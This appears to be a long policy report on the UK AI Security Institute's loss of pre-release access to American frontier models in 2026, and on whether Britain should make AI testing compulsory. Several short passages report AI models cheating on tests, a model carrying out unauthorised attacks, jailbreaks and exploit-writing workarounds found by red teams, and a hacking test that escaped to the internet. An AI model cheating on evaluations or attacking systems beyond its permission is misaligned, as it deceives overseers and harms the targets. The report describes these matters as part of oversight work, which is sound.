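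AISI's publications give some reassurance. The institute named the models that cheated, reported GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks and disclosed its own failure in July. But AISI has no equivalent of the board that reported every year on the Huawei inspectors in Banbury, so no outside body can say whether it is withholding anything.

AISI answers the criticism by saying that it can switch off developers' filters because it is a trusted partner, and that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is a voluntary collaboration that improves their security. This is a reasonable defence, given developers' wariness of the EU's AI Office. The defence has not yet been tested in the hardest case, in which AISI says publicly that a model is too dangerous to release and the developer wants to release it anyway. Nobody knows whether that developer would then let AISI test its next model.

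## What happened when Washington restricted British access in 2026?

In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Claude Mythos Preview, as The Star reported. The US government later cut off every foreign user of two American models in a single evening. In September, Anthropic launched a newer Mythos model without letting AISI test it first.

### A voluntary first look

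On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order required American agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for these models. Developers could give the US government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", and they would choose those partners together with the government. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

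The order did not mention AISI or any foreign government. But if AISI counted as one of the "other trusted partners", it might have to wait until the Americans had finished. The agencies completed the scheme in August, but the White House did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme.

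AISI's red team, whose staff play the part of attackers, had already tested Fable 5's safeguards. Its leader, Xander Davies, wrote on launch day that the team had found a jailbreak "within a few hours of access". The jailbreak worked on single questions, and after two more days of effort it also worked on some multi-step tasks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so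 it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic attributed the directive to work by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Some early coverage had linked the directive to AISI's jailbreak instead.

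The seriousness of this flaw is in dispute. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. The company had an interest in downplaying the flaw, but the government could easily have checked its claim.

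### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Britain is not one of those countries, and the law firm found no precedent for using these powers to control access by all foreigners.

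It was also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, but never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not yet have that power.

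The government's best reply is probably that access could give away some of the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because under American rules giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

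Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the consultation process in the export control law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require their review (S&P Global, 2026). On 23 June an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The department withdrew it a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on whether access is an export.

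These doubts did not help Britain. Anthropic obeyed the directive the same day, although it disagreed with it, and a full court case would probably have outlasted the controls.

### How the controls ended

Starmer's government spent the weekend after the directive lobbying for a British exemption. An unnamed source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The source may have been exaggerating, but Britain got no exemption, as it had got none from the McMahon Act in 1946.

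On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners", which Anthropic described as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the US government earlier access to its most important models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. The announcement contained no similar promise to Britain. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the administration's approach as volatile and damaging to global safety efforts.

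AISI itself probably lost access in June, though there seems to be no public statement either way. The directive covered foreign organisations as well as individuals, and Anthropic said it had disabled the models for all users. AISI's planned office in San Francisco would not have helped, since the directive also applied to foreigners in the United States. AISI was using Mythos 5 again by 28 July, when it discovered that one of its hacking tests had reached the real internet.

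The interruption did little harm to AISI's pre-release testing of Fable 5, because that work was over by 9 June. It could have delayed any follow-up tests.

### The September request

In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

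Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given it to AISI for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had received it (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The EU was further behind, as its cybersecurity agency did not have Mythos 5.1 either and began testing the older Mythos 5 only that month, after months of talks (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

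On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An American official told Politico the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, as Stan recounts in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The official added that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

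That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Fable 5 in June, before the model launched. It may fairly describe American policy after the dispute over that model.

Neither official gave a name, the White House did not comment, and nobody has published the request. The best evidence on the record is Anthropic's launch announcement, in which the company wrote that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to include international partners. Henry de Zoete also acknowledged that AISI lacked access. It is therefore well established that AISI went without the model, and the American government was probably the main reason. But the date of the request is not public, so Anthropic may have decided to restrict access before the White House asked. It is also unclear whether OpenAI withheld anything.

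Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The article mentions Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had launched on 22 September. But Stan, describing the same Politico story, names only Mythos 5.1 as withheld. The "second" refusal may be a second news report about that model, so the claim that Anthropic withheld two models remains unconfirmed.

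### Why did Washington reverse the request?

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and that developers could again give AISI their models before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is better evidence that access had returned, at least to OpenAI's models.

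Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The restriction probably lasted longer, because AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal. It is unclear when AISI received that model.

According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the Telegraph credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. This is plausible, but it flatters British ministers. Lobbying had failed in June, when the prime minister's office backed it, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Burnham met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, but it is unclear whether they discussed AISI.

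The administration also wanted more checks on AI by then, which gave it less reason to keep an experienced tester away. AI companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, and on 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The administration may also have finished its own tests of Mythos 5.1, which would have removed the stated reason for the hold. The companies may have pressed for the change too. Anthropic had said it wanted to widen access "as quickly as possible", but there is no public evidence that it lobbied on AISI's behalf.

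British lobbying most likely worked in October because Britain was asking for something the administration no longer minded giving. In June Britain had wanted an exemption from a formal national security order, a much larger concession. No published agreement prevents the White House from making the same request again.

### Why a request was enough

| | June directive | September request |
|---|---|---|
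| Source | Commerce Department | Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Legal force | Licence requirement, with penalties | None known |
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | New OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| Who lost access | All foreigners by law; all users in practice | AISI |
| Length | 18 days | 17 days between press reports; possibly 40 or more for Mythos 5.1 |
| Main evidence | The letter and company statements | Unnamed officials, plus Anthropic's launch announcement |

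Neither restriction depended on who owned data centres in Britain. As in the Slough example, Lutnick's letter went to the developer and covered its models wherever they ran. British-owned servers would have helped only if Britain had held a usable copy of the weights and been willing to defy the directive.

By September the White House could get what it wanted from developers without issuing an order. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Developers had just seen Anthropic lose its newest product for 18 days, and they also want American government contracts. RUSI observes that whatever a company offers voluntarily "can also be commanded".

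Informal requests are also harder to challenge. A customer could sue over the June letter, and members of Congress could question it. In September there was no public document to challenge, and a company is normally free to withhold an unreleased model. AISI could not accuse Anthropic of breaking a binding promise, because their agreement is voluntary.

Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, argues that AISI's access had always depended on patronage, first from the companies and now, officials suspect, from the US government. This fairly describes AISI's legal position but understates what it offers in return, since a patron who receives useful vulnerability reports has some reason to keep granting access. In September, that was not enough to get AISI the model before launch.

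### What a delay of weeks costs

A short hold can use up all the time AISI has before a launch. If a 17-day hold had begun on 10 November, the day AISI started testing GPT-6.2 Astra, testing could not have started until the 27th, when the model was already on sale.

The first look in the June executive order could have the same effect. If a developer gave the US government the full 30 days and then opened the model to its other partners a week before the public, AISI would have a week to test it. That is enough for useful work, since its staff found their first jailbreak in Fable 5 in only a few hours. If the partners and the public got the model on the same day, AISI would have no time to test it before release. A hold does little harm to testing if the developer postpones the launch to compensate, but Anthropic did not do so with Mythos 5.1.

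AISI can still learn a lot from a model after release, and its findings can lead to repairs, but these take time. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to deal with Amazon's report and bring Fable 5 back, even though having its newest model offline gave it a strong reason to hurry. When testers find a flaw after launch, attackers may be able to exploit it until the developer fixes it. Finding it the day before launch is only slightly better, because the developer must then postpone the release or go ahead with a known weakness.

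Missing the test of Mythos 5.1 probably did limited harm, because only approved organisations could use the model. The same delay would matter more for a model that millions of people could use on the day of its release.

American testing only partly makes up for the loss of British access. If AISI and CAISI each had a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, one institute working alone would miss it 40% of the time, but both would miss it only 16% of the time if their chances were independent. The real benefit of a second tester is smaller because the two institutes share methods and probably overlook some of the same flaws.

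Britain also needs the results for its own defence. During a hold, American organisations with access can use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in their networks, while British organisations have to wait. Unless Washington shares its findings, British ministers do not know what the model can do.

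## Could Britain make testing compulsory without losing the models?

When AISI went without new American models in September 2026, it had no legal remedy, because no British law entitled it to them. Parliament could pass such a law, but the British government objects that developers or the US government might respond by keeping the models out of Britain.

### What British law requires today

Britain has no general AI law. It relies on separate rules for data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A government spokesperson conceded in September that this framework might not "always be sufficient".

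Some of these rules are powerful but narrow. The Information Commissioner can inspect how a company handles personal data and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commissioner could penalise a developer for training a model on stolen medical records, but not because the model was too good at hacking. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the purchase of a sensitive company, but not the release of a model.

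The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also lets ministers make emergency regulations when a serious emergency has happened or is about to happen. The regulations expire after 30 days, or much sooner if Parliament does not approve them. An alarming test result weeks before a model's launch might not count as an emergency.

None of these laws gives officials a general right to test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses, in its chapter on problems with existing protections, testing by regulators before a product reaches the market.

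Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Ministers then delayed the bill, reportedly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies and wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration. Starmer left office in July 2026 without introducing it.

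### New powers in a cyber security bill

Ministers have since turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the 2018 rules for the computer systems behind essential services and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

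In August 2026 the government proposed a new power to stop essential services from buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). It wants to adapt the 2021 telecoms law that it used against Huawei. Under that law ministers give their orders to the British buyer, so a foreign supplier can lose its British customers even if it has no office or bank account in Britain. Ministers might try to use the new power against a developer that refused to let anyone examine its model, though it is not a testing scheme.

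On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would consider using the Bill to guard against loss of control, in which AI systems evade human oversight (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). Narayan also asked, but did not at that point require, AI developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control.

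A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse. A developer could come under the Bill indirectly, as a critical supplier, if an energy company or a data centre uses its model.

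Both accounts could be right, because the government plans to settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting the industry. Ministers write these rules under powers in an Act, and Parliament can normally accept or reject them but not amend them. Ministers could use the clause just to collect incident reports, or they might be able to build a testing regime on it. Smith complains that Parliament had little time to examine such a wide power. Peers had already worried about how much the Bill left to ministers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* includes a proposal by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, to remove a minister's power to change how Parliament scrutinises the Bill's codes of practice.

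As introduced in November 2025, the Bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches. If the same limits applied to AI developers, a large one could owe hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain could collect a fine from a company's British bank accounts and property, but probably not from its headquarters in California. American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penal laws, and most US states' rules on recognising foreign judgments exclude fines.

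The Bill was close to becoming law in early December. The Commons had passed it on 16 June, and a Lords committee examined it on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. The two Houses send amendments back and forth until they agree on a text.

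### A proposed power to shut down data centres

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more drastic new clause, which would let the government create a power for a minister to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The clause had eleven other sponsors, including two Conservatives. Its text is in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*.

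The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer system, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

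Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular drills. Ignoring these requirements would be a crime. The minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

This would give Britain a faster and clearer way to stop a data centre than it has now. But the clause deals with emergencies that have already begun, so a minister could not use it just because AISI had found a dangerous ability before launch. The first condition also requires a compromised computer system, so the power would not apply if someone used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon and no network had been affected.

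The clause also puts its duties on data centre operators, not developers, so it would not apply to a copy of the model abroad. Peers were still asking the government for an emergency "kill switch" in September, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

### The committee's ten gaps

On 18 November the cross-party committee of MPs that oversees business and technology policy published a much wider plan. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law and policy:

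1. No definition of the harms and risks that society will accept.
2. No statutory power to get access to models.
3. No independent check on developers' safety claims.
4. Too little control over how developers train, contain and use models internally.
5. No requirement to show evidence of safety before release.
6. No compulsory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
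8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
9. Weak rules on liability and compensation.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The second and seventh matter most for British influence. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, or any action when AISI and the developer disagree about safety. It also notes that AISI is not a regulator, so either another body would have to enforce any new powers or AISI's own role would have to change.

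Britain could fill some of the gaps more easily than others. Parliament can protect a whistleblower in a London office without any other country's agreement. Controlling what a developer does inside its San Francisco laboratory is much harder, because Britain can only block the sale of the resulting product in the UK. The committee says that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", so it also wants an international convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can secure while chairing the G20 in 2027.

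### The case for keeping tests voluntary

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent testing before release in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said that such a law would be counter-productive and that no country could pass one alone (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He worried that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models".

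Spelled out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. A legal duty would put a burden on developers that voluntary testing does not.
2. Developers, or the American government, would respond by withholding models from Britain.
3. Britain would then lose both the technology and its early view of the risks.
4. So testing should stay voluntary.

Reynolds also said that Britain cannot simply "pass a law and these risks will go away", as Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. That is true, since a model released only in America could still help someone attack a British hospital. But voluntary tests would not remove these risks either, so this is not a reason to prefer them to compulsory ones.

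Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Because the companies want British customers, this answers the claim that there would be nobody to regulate. Some other governments are also acting without waiting for a global agreement. The EU already has a law that allows compulsory evaluations. Australia's government has proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent got into a health insurance data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

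A few days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called in a speech for testing before release to become the norm. Her call is compatible with Reynolds's position, because testing can become the norm without a law. But it makes his position harder to defend, because a country that considers testing essential has to decide what to do when a company refuses.

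The prime minister had also seemed to want more than goodwill. On 30 November Burnham gave MPs four principles for AI: human control, transparency, use of AI for good, and independent experts who can check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside their laboratories (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He presented them as the start of an international conversation, so Reynolds was not openly disagreeing with him. But in October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese 2026) had described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

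### How heavy would the burden be?

The tests themselves are a small burden. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days. Several of the largest developers already have agreements with AISI, so a law that mandated only what they do now would require little extra staff or computing from them.

A legal duty would have other drawbacks. If a regulator could use what a developer showed the testers as evidence, the developer would have to be more careful about what it shared, involve more lawyers and answer more slowly. Officials might also demand tests or access that the developer considered pointless or risky, such as a copy of the weights, and the developer could no longer simply refuse.

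Delay would probably be the largest burden on developers. A law could require them to hand over a model two weeks before launch and let them launch it whatever the result. Or it could forbid the launch until a regulator approved it, which might take two weeks or six months. Developers would have good reason to fear the second version, especially when a rival was about to release something better. So Reynolds is right that a duty adds a burden, but its size depends almost entirely on how Parliament writes the rule.

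### Who would withhold the models?

A developer would compare the cost of the test with the cost of keeping its model out of Britain. In an invented example, a company earns £100 million a month in Britain and each new model stays on the market for six months. Keeping a model out of Britain would cost the company £600 million. Delaying the British launch by two weeks for testing would cost about £50 million at most, so the company would do better to take the test.

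If Britain demanded the test before the company released the model anywhere, two weeks of lost sales worldwide could cost the company £1.5 billion, and it would do better to give up the British market. A rule that covers only British sales is therefore much safer for Britain than one that delays release worldwide, though Americans might have a model while British users wait.

Evidence from earlier rules roughly fits this. Data protection rules probably delayed some models in Britain, and Apple gave up one feature without leaving the country, though neither case involved a compulsory safety test. A developer might also accept a larger loss than the sums imply to discourage other governments from copying Britain, because complying with twenty different national tests would be a serious nuisance.

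Some developers may welcome rules. Burnham told MPs that people in the industry, worried about how fast AI was advancing, had said that intervention was needed. That is easy to say to a prime minister, and a company that wants global rules to bind its rivals may still dislike a British rule that applies only to companies selling in Britain. Still, the comments suggest that some companies would stay if Britain passed a law.

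The more worrying part of Reynolds's second step is the American government, which can withhold models for reasons unrelated to a developer's British revenue. Its tariff threats over the digital services tax show how it may treat a foreign law it dislikes. In the Apple dispute, though, it seems to have stopped objecting once the British order covered only British users.

Britain also lost access twice in 2026, even though it had no testing law. The Commons science committee concluded in July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Keeping tests voluntary therefore doesn't protect Britain from being cut off, though a law could make a cutoff more likely. Reynolds has shown that this extra risk exists, but he still needs to show that it outweighs what Britain would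 gain from compulsory testing.

### Would AISI see less?

Reynolds's third step combines two losses that need not happen together. A developer could stop selling in Britain and still send its models to AISI for testing because it found the results useful. It could also keep selling to British customers while refusing to show AISI anything early, which is legal today.

A law would rule out the second case. Any model on sale in Britain would have been tested, even if its developer did not want to work with AISI. But the law would not cover models that developers did not sell in Britain, and those may be the ones AISI most needs to see. Mythos 5.1, for example, went only to approved American organisations at first. AISI could get such a model only if the developer chose to share it, and a company in a legal dispute with the British government might refuse.

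The risk of losing early access to American models is a serious argument against turning AISI into a regulator. British officials fear that AISI could lose that access even if the regulator were a separate new body, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. The developers' caution towards the EU's AI Office suggests that the fear is reasonable.

Parliament could reduce the danger by keeping the two jobs apart. Air accident investigators try to find out why a plane crashed but do not decide who should pay for it, and the law restricts the use of what witnesses tell them so that pilots will speak freely. AISI could likewise go on receiving models in confidence while a regulator checked that each developer had passed a test by an approved laboratory. But developers would know that AISI would have to tell the regulator if it found something dangerous enough, so the separation could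 never reassure them completely.

A weakness of voluntary access is that the company decides what outsiders learn. Questioning Burnham in November, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but a public body with a legal right to the full version could at least have judged whether it did.

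So the argument for keeping testing voluntary does not rule out every kind of compulsory testing law. It is strong against a rule that blocks a model everywhere until a British regulator approves it. It is much weaker against a rule that does not affect ordinary customers, or one that requires only what a developer already does elsewhere.

### Three ways to write the duty

Parliament could impose the duty on every developer whose frontier models are available in Britain. It could instead bar the government and critical services, such as hospitals, banks and power companies, from using a frontier model that has not passed a test. Or it could pass a general duty now that takes effect only when another major jurisdiction, such as the United States, has a similar one.

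| Design | Enforcement against a firm with no British assets | Main gap | Risk of losing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on all developers | Fines it may never pay; court orders against websites, payment firms and British hosts | Downloaded open-weight models | Highest |
| Condition of sale to government and critical services | Orders to the British buyer | Everyone else in Britain | Moderate, mostly for those buyers |
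| Duty that waits for another jurisdiction | The same tools as the general duty, plus whatever the other jurisdiction can do | The wait, which may never end | Lowest |

The general duty would cover the most people. It would work fairly well against the large American developers, which have staff and customers in Britain, but they already cooperate with AISI. A Chinese firm that publishes open weights and has no business in Britain could ignore the duty and refuse to pay the fine, as 4chan did when Ofcom fined it. A court could order British internet providers to block the firm's website, but people would already have copies of the model, and other sites would offer it too.

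A condition of sale avoids most of this trouble because it binds the buyer. If a hospital breaks the rule, the regulator deals with the hospital, whether the developer is in California or Hangzhou. This also works for open-weight models, since the regulator can tell a power company not to run one. Some of the necessary law already exists. Under the Procurement Act 2023, ministers can bar a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would define many of the critical services. Ministers could then use the August power to deal with a supplier they considered dangerous.

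The condition would be harder to administer than it looks. A hospital may use booking software that sends questions to an AI model without the hospital's staff knowing which one, so the condition would have to require software suppliers to disclose which models they use and report any changes. It could also hurt the organisations it is meant to protect. A power company may urgently need the newest model to find security flaws in its own network, so a regulator would need the power to grant quick exemptions.

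This design would limit the damage if Reynolds is right. If a developer refused the test, a hospital would have to use an older model or a rival's, but the developer could still sell its newest one to everyone else in Britain. The design would not protect the general public, and a criminal could still use an untested model.

The most careful answer to his fears is a testing duty that takes effect only after another jurisdiction imposes one. If the United States made testing compulsory, developers would have to do the work anyway, and Britain could accept the American results or add a few tests of its own. The US government would also find it harder to call the British rule an attack on American companies. British Acts often contain sections that ministers bring into force later, so Parliament could pass the duty now without it taking effect immediately.

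When the duty applied would depend largely on which jurisdictions counted. If the EU's existing powers were enough, it might apply at once, even though European law only lets the AI Office evaluate a model in certain cases and does not require an official test before every release. If only an American law counted, Congress would decide when Britain could require tests. The duty would also be no easier than the general one to enforce against a firm with no British assets. The other country's regulator could help only if it had power over the firm itself.

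On this evidence, a condition of sale is the best place to start, because Britain can enforce it without a foreign court or a developer's consent. The same law could also include a dormant general duty at little risk. Ministers may not need a new bill for the condition of sale if the October clause is as broad as Smith believes.

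## What does Britain have that American labs and Washington want?

A developer will accept a British testing rule only if leaving Britain would be worse for it than complying. Besides customers, Britain has AISI's testers, secret intelligence, London's AI researchers and land for data centres. Each of these gives Britain leverage only if the labs or Washington value it and can't easily replace it, and if Britain could withhold it without doing itself too much harm.

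The table puts these assets in rough order of strength, judged mainly by what companies and the American government did in 2026.

| Asset | Who wants it | Nearest substitute | What withholding it would cost Britain | Would a threat be believed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British customers | Every developer | Customers elsewhere | Use of the model | Against one developer, yes; against all, hardly |
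| AISI's testers | Developers and CAISI | CAISI and private testers | Its early view of new models | No |
| Google DeepMind's London staff | Google | New staff elsewhere, over years | Jobs and tax revenue | No |
| An independent government's endorsement | Developers selling abroad | Other countries' institutes | AISI's reputation, if it did so unfairly | Rarely |
| Secret knowledge of threats | Washington and developers | American agencies | American intelligence in return | No |
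| Government contracts | Developers | Private customers | The cost of switching | Yes, but the sums are small |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices | Both companies | Other European cities | Jobs | No |
| Sites and electricity | Cloud companies and developers | Sites abroad | Investment | Yes, with little effect |
| Inspect software | Testers in many countries | The copies they already have | Goodwill | No |

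Washington also wants bigger things from Britain, such as air bases. But a threat to close them over AI testing would not be credible, because Britain would risk losing American missile maintenance and intelligence.

### What AISI can offer and what it can withhold

In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton calls AISI one of Britain's few sources of international leverage in AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly sees British AI companies as something Britain can offer the United States and China in return for those countries' capabilities.

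AISI can offer American labs useful safety testing. CEPA reports that it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. OpenAI credited AISI's reports with only some fixes, but even a few would be valuable. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic had shown government testers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information. It probably would not have taken that risk unless it found the testing useful.

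AISI's skill at testing models gives companies a reason to include Britain, but Britain can't put much pressure on them by threatening to withhold that help. If AISI refused to test a model, British ministers would know less about it, and a developer in a hurry might welcome the refusal.

Inspect, AISI's testing software, gives Britain even less bargaining power, because it is open source and American testers could keep using and improving their copies if Britain stopped work on it. But it does give Britain influence over how others test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard, which would help British testing firms whose staff already know it.

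### Secrets that Washington can mostly get elsewhere

A tester who asks a model about a pathogen or a warhead needs to know whether the answer is correct, and sometimes only people with security clearance know. Britain has such people at GCHQ, the Porton Down defence laboratory and AWE, which builds its warheads. AISI has close links to these organisations. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, according to The Star.

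American developers can get similar help at home. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The White House later briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and others on plans for intelligence agencies to review new models, as Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*.

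British agencies surely know some things that American ones don't. But Britain also receives a lot of American intelligence through the Five Eyes, a sharing arrangement that includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If Britain held back a warning about a biological weapon to win a dispute over model access, it would endanger both its own people and the intelligence sharing.

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that AISI's partnership with the US government was "very robust" because of the Five Eyes. The September request is evidence against that, since the White House still put AISI behind American agencies. The intelligence relationship may have helped reverse the request, though there is no public evidence that it did.

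Developers also need protection from spies. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said the developers' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to Butcher. GCHQ could help protect the developers' London offices, but the developers can turn to American agencies for help with the servers in the United States.

### DeepMind and the other London laboratories

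Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with an American research group, Google Brain, in 2023. Google could not quickly replace the London staff. Many have families in the city and could find other work there if Google tried to move them.

But Britain has no practical way to withhold DeepMind's researchers. They work for Google, which owns the models they build. Ministers can't undo DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google either, because their powers under the National Security and Investment Act only cover deals completed since November 2020. They could try to use export controls to stop London staff from sending new research to California, but Google would probably move its sensitive work abroad, and other companies would become more reluctant to hire in Britain.

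DeepMind's London location may not have guaranteed AISI access to its models. Butcher, citing The Telegraph, lists DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers whose unreleased models AISI could test again in October. If that is right, an American request had stopped AISI from testing the models of a laboratory in its own city. Earlier reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so DeepMind's inclusion is uncertain. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has also supported creating an American standards body, according to CEPA.

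DeepMind is more useful to Britain as a company it can regulate. If Parliament gave inspectors the power to question staff and read internal documents, they could use that power at DeepMind's London offices without asking a foreign court. Google could keep some information from its London staff, but that would make their jobs harder.

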